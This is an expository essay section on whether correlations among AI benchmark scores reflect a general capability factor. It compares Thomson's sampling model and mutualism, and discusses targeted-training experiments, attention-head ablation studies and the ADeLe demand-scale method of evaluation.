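In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's equations could hold without a general intelligence. He supposed that the mind has many small, unrelated abilities, and that every test draws on a random selection of them.

Suppose that AI models have 1,000 such abilities, each with a variance of 1. One benchmark uses half of them, another uses 80%, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in the abilities used. If the selections are random, about 400 abilities count towards both scores. The covariance is then 400 and the variances are 500 and 800, so the correlation is 400/√(500 × 800), or 0.63. For benchmarks that use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the abilities, the expected correlation is

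r = p₁p₂ / √(p₁p₂) = √(p₁p₂)

This equals √p₁ × √p₂, the correlation that a single factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ would produce. Benchmarks that used 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the abilities would on average have the same correlations as the earlier example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so they would pass the test that four benchmarks make possible.

The factor in Thomson's model is the total of all 1,000 abilities, and a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that total. Models with a high total tend to score higher on every benchmark, but each ability contributes only a thousandth of the variance in the total. Krakauer mentions Thomson's explanation as a standard criticism of the general factor in people.

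Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe the positive manifold in this model as "essentially a measurement artifact", because tests that each measured a single ability wouldn't correlate. They also report objections to the model, for example that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor and that some closely related tests correlate only modestly. They are unsure how robust these findings are.

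### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and other colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

Here x_i is the level of ability i, a_i is its growth rate, K_i is the limit it would reach on its own, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. People differ in their limits, but a person's limit for one ability is unrelated to their limit for another. Growth stops when

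x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

If two abilities have equally variable limits and each helps the other with M = 0.3, their final levels correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. With many abilities, much weaker help can produce correlations this high. If twelve abilities all help one another with M = 0.07, every pair correlates at about 0.63. A single factor with loadings of about 0.80 would give identical correlations, so it is impossible to tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

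Something similar could happen while a model trains. A model that gets better at reading may learn more from a mathematics textbook, and its mathematics may then help it learn physics. The limit K_i would correspond to the level the model could reach in one subject, given its size and its data on that subject, without help from other subjects. If mutualism were the main cause, scores should be nearly uncorrelated early in training and become more correlated later. Researchers could check this with copies of many models saved during training. The models would need to be similar in size, because size differences could also strengthen the correlations over time.

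Improving one skill can also weaken another, since a model has a fixed number of parameters and a limited training budget. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models of the same size pretrained on different mixtures of data. At 240 million parameters, many benchmarks correlated negatively, especially when a common-sense benchmark was compared with another kind. At 1 billion parameters, the correlations were more consistently positive, especially between science benchmarks. Part of the trade-off comes from the study's design, because a mixture with more of one kind of text has proportionally less of another. Still, the results suggest that models differing only in their training data won't necessarily show a strong positive manifold.

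### A cause of scores or a summary of them

Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish two interpretations of a factor. In a reflective interpretation, the factor causes the scores, as temperature causes the readings on a set of imperfect thermometers. In a formative interpretation, the factor summarises the scores, as a stock market index summarises share prices. If one company's shares rise, the index rises, but this doesn't make the other companies more valuable.

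For many uses, such as ranking models or filling in missing scores, a capability factor only needs to summarize how scores correlate. It doesn't matter what produced the correlations, as long as the new models resemble the old ones. But forecasting the effect of new training requires a factor that causes performance. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on more coding problems and wants to know whether it will get better at legal questions. The correlation between coding and law scores among existing models may come from differences in size, which the new training won't change.

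### What an experiment would have to show

If training aimed at one benchmark works through a general factor, it should raise standardised scores on the others in proportion to their loadings.

Passing this test would still not rule out Thomson's model. In the example with 1,000 abilities, suppose training strengthens all 500 abilities that the first benchmark uses by the same amount. A benchmark that uses 80% of all abilities (800) includes about 400 of these, and one that uses 20% (200) includes about 100. In standard deviations, their gains are proportional to 400/√800 and 100/√200, or 14.1 and 7.1. This two-to-one ratio is the same as the ratio of their loadings (0.89 and 0.45).

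Proportional gains would therefore be evidence against an artefact such as kinship between models, but not for a single cause. Narrower training would be more informative. If it strengthened only a few small abilities, scores would rise only on the benchmarks that use them, whereas changing a single general cause would affect all benchmarks with equally high loadings.

### Experiments with targeted training

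Recent studies have trained models on one kind of problem and tested them on others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on one category of reasoning problems. Training on algorithmic problems raised scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the model remained poor at the games.

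A shared reasoning ability could explain these gains, but so could overlapping small abilities or better habits in answering questions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) suggests that this kind of training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. In tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on other subjects consistently helped with easier benchmarks, such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but helped little or not at all with harder ones, such as the AIME mathematics competition and ARC-AGI. This doesn't rule out a common cause, because on an S-shaped curve the score on a very hard benchmark rises little even when ability improves.

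The results of *When Domains Interact* (2026) are harder to reconcile with one general factor. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Mathematics scores rose whichever subject they used, but logic and puzzle scores each rose mainly after training on their own subject. If logic training had improved mathematics through a general factor, puzzle scores should have risen too, unless they barely depend on that factor.

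The effect of training also depends on the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen3's training improved its coding but not everything else. Jin and colleagues' causal ordering had a similar problem, since their instruction training raised mathematics scores in only two of four models.

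These results are evidence against using one set of loadings to forecast the effects of training on every model. They fit a mixture of shared and specific abilities better than they fit a single general cause. A direct test would estimate loadings from many models, then train several unrelated base models on each benchmark in turn and compare the gains with the loadings. Giving every model the same practice with the test formats first, as in the train-before-test experiments, would help avoid mistaking better formatting for transfer of a skill.

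### Experiments that disable part of a model

Researchers can also switch off part of a model and see which scores fall. They often target attention heads, which let a model use information from earlier in a text. If the model relies on that part for the skill behind a factor, disabling it should lower scores on the benchmarks that load on that factor and leave other scores unchanged.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads that mattered most for GSM8K. The researchers disabled these heads by setting their output either to zero or to its average value, and also disabled five random heads for comparison. The table shows the average change in scores, in percent.

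| Heads disabled | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five, set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Top five, set to average | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 | −0.2 to −2.8 |

(For the random heads, the last column covers six separate benchmarks.)

The researchers chose the heads for their effect on GSM8K, so the fall in arithmetic scores is the more useful result. It is good evidence that the two tests share a mechanism in this model, and that the mechanism isn't general. It also counts against the simplest version of Thomson's model, in which a small ability that matters for mathematics is just as likely to matter for any other benchmark.

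*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) made a broader comparison, using six models and 46 tasks that covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For every task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most. Disabling the neurons for a language task lowered performance by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models then made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning instead led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Language neurons were the most selective, so the other domains were less clearly separate.

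These experiments give evidence for some narrower skills, but they can't rule out a cause for a general factor. That cause may be something like the amount of training, which affects every mechanism at once.

Damage that lowers every score isn't evidence of a general ability. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling a handful of critical neurons can cripple a language model, while disabling 1,000 neurons elsewhere does only moderate harm. Similarly, cutting the power to a computer stops all its programs, but the power supply doesn't explain why one program is better than another.

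A mechanism can also seem unimportant because other parts of the model compensate for its loss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five heads in each model that seemed most responsible for continuing repeated sequences. This removed 3.6% to 63.7% of the models' advantage on repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, disabling a connected group of 443 heads removed 97.1%, compared with 2.9% for 443 of the remaining heads.

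Disabling heads can even improve a score. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), disabling a few heads raised SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. The heads may have interfered with an ability the model already had. An analyst should therefore look at the pattern across many benchmarks, and repeat the experiment in several models, before treating a mechanism as the cause of a factor.

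### Defining abilities by what tasks demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales before testing any model, instead of extracting factors from scores. Eleven scales describe cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five describe knowledge of different subjects. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. The method is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

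GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Written rubrics describe each level and give examples. A separate scale, unguessability, measures how hard the answer is to guess.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly. To estimate knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues use only questions whose demand for that knowledge is at least as high as every other demand. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on this scale. This score depends only on that model's answers, so adding other models to the study can't change it. But a question at level 3 for science may also be at level 3 for reasoning, so weak reasoning could lower a model's science score.

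Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 models to predict success on new questions from the ratings. The table shows the AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) added the results in the last two rows in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*.

| Information used for prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
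| All demand scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The demand scales predict best on new benchmarks, where the other methods are less accurate. But a single GPT-4o rating of each item's difficulty, from 1 to 5, gives most of the same accuracy there, so the advantage of 18 separate scales over one is real but fairly small. None of the alternatives in the table is a factor model, so the comparison doesn't show that demand scales predict better than factors.

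Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure may come from GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the AUC was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-405B, and an AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions.

### The case against factor studies, and against the scales

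In a 2026 article, the ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI research has neither. The team says changing models and narrow test batteries explain why Burnell and colleagues found three factors while Ilić and Gignac found one. This is probably part of the explanation, but the number of factors also depends on the rules for counting them, as Zhu's battery showed.

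The team also argues that such uneven performance is inconsistent with models having only one to three capabilities. This argument is weaker, because a factor model allows for variation specific to each benchmark. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with surprising failures on particular tasks.

The ratings give some support to Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping abilities. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand. By the team's criteria, nine of them did not properly measure any of the abilities they claim to measure. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required several kinds of knowledge. If most benchmarks mix many demands, their scores could correlate even if the underlying abilities did not.

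One objection to demand scales is that they rest on theories developed mainly for humans and other animals. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that "all taxonomies are culture-laden". A co-author's post, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, explicitly assumes that universal cognitive capabilities exist and that the existing literature covers them well. If AI models have an important ability with no human counterpart, a factor analysis might detect it as an unexplained pattern, but a fixed list of human abilities would leave it out.

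Another objection is that a language model made the ratings. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the consensus of five people at an average of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed the predictions, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B made them only moderately worse. The ratings are therefore fairly reproducible, but ratings by people and by language models could be wrong in the same way about what makes a question hard for an AI model.

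As with factors, accurate prediction doesn't show whether the 18 scales correspond to real abilities. Using only six of the 19 measures lowered the AUC on new benchmarks from 0.75 to 0.74. The most useful measures also differed between model families: logical reasoning ranked second for Llama models but wasn't among the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. A stronger test would be to rewrite questions to raise one demand while keeping the others fixed, then check whether the models with low ability on that scale are the ones that start to fail. This would be much cheaper than retraining models.
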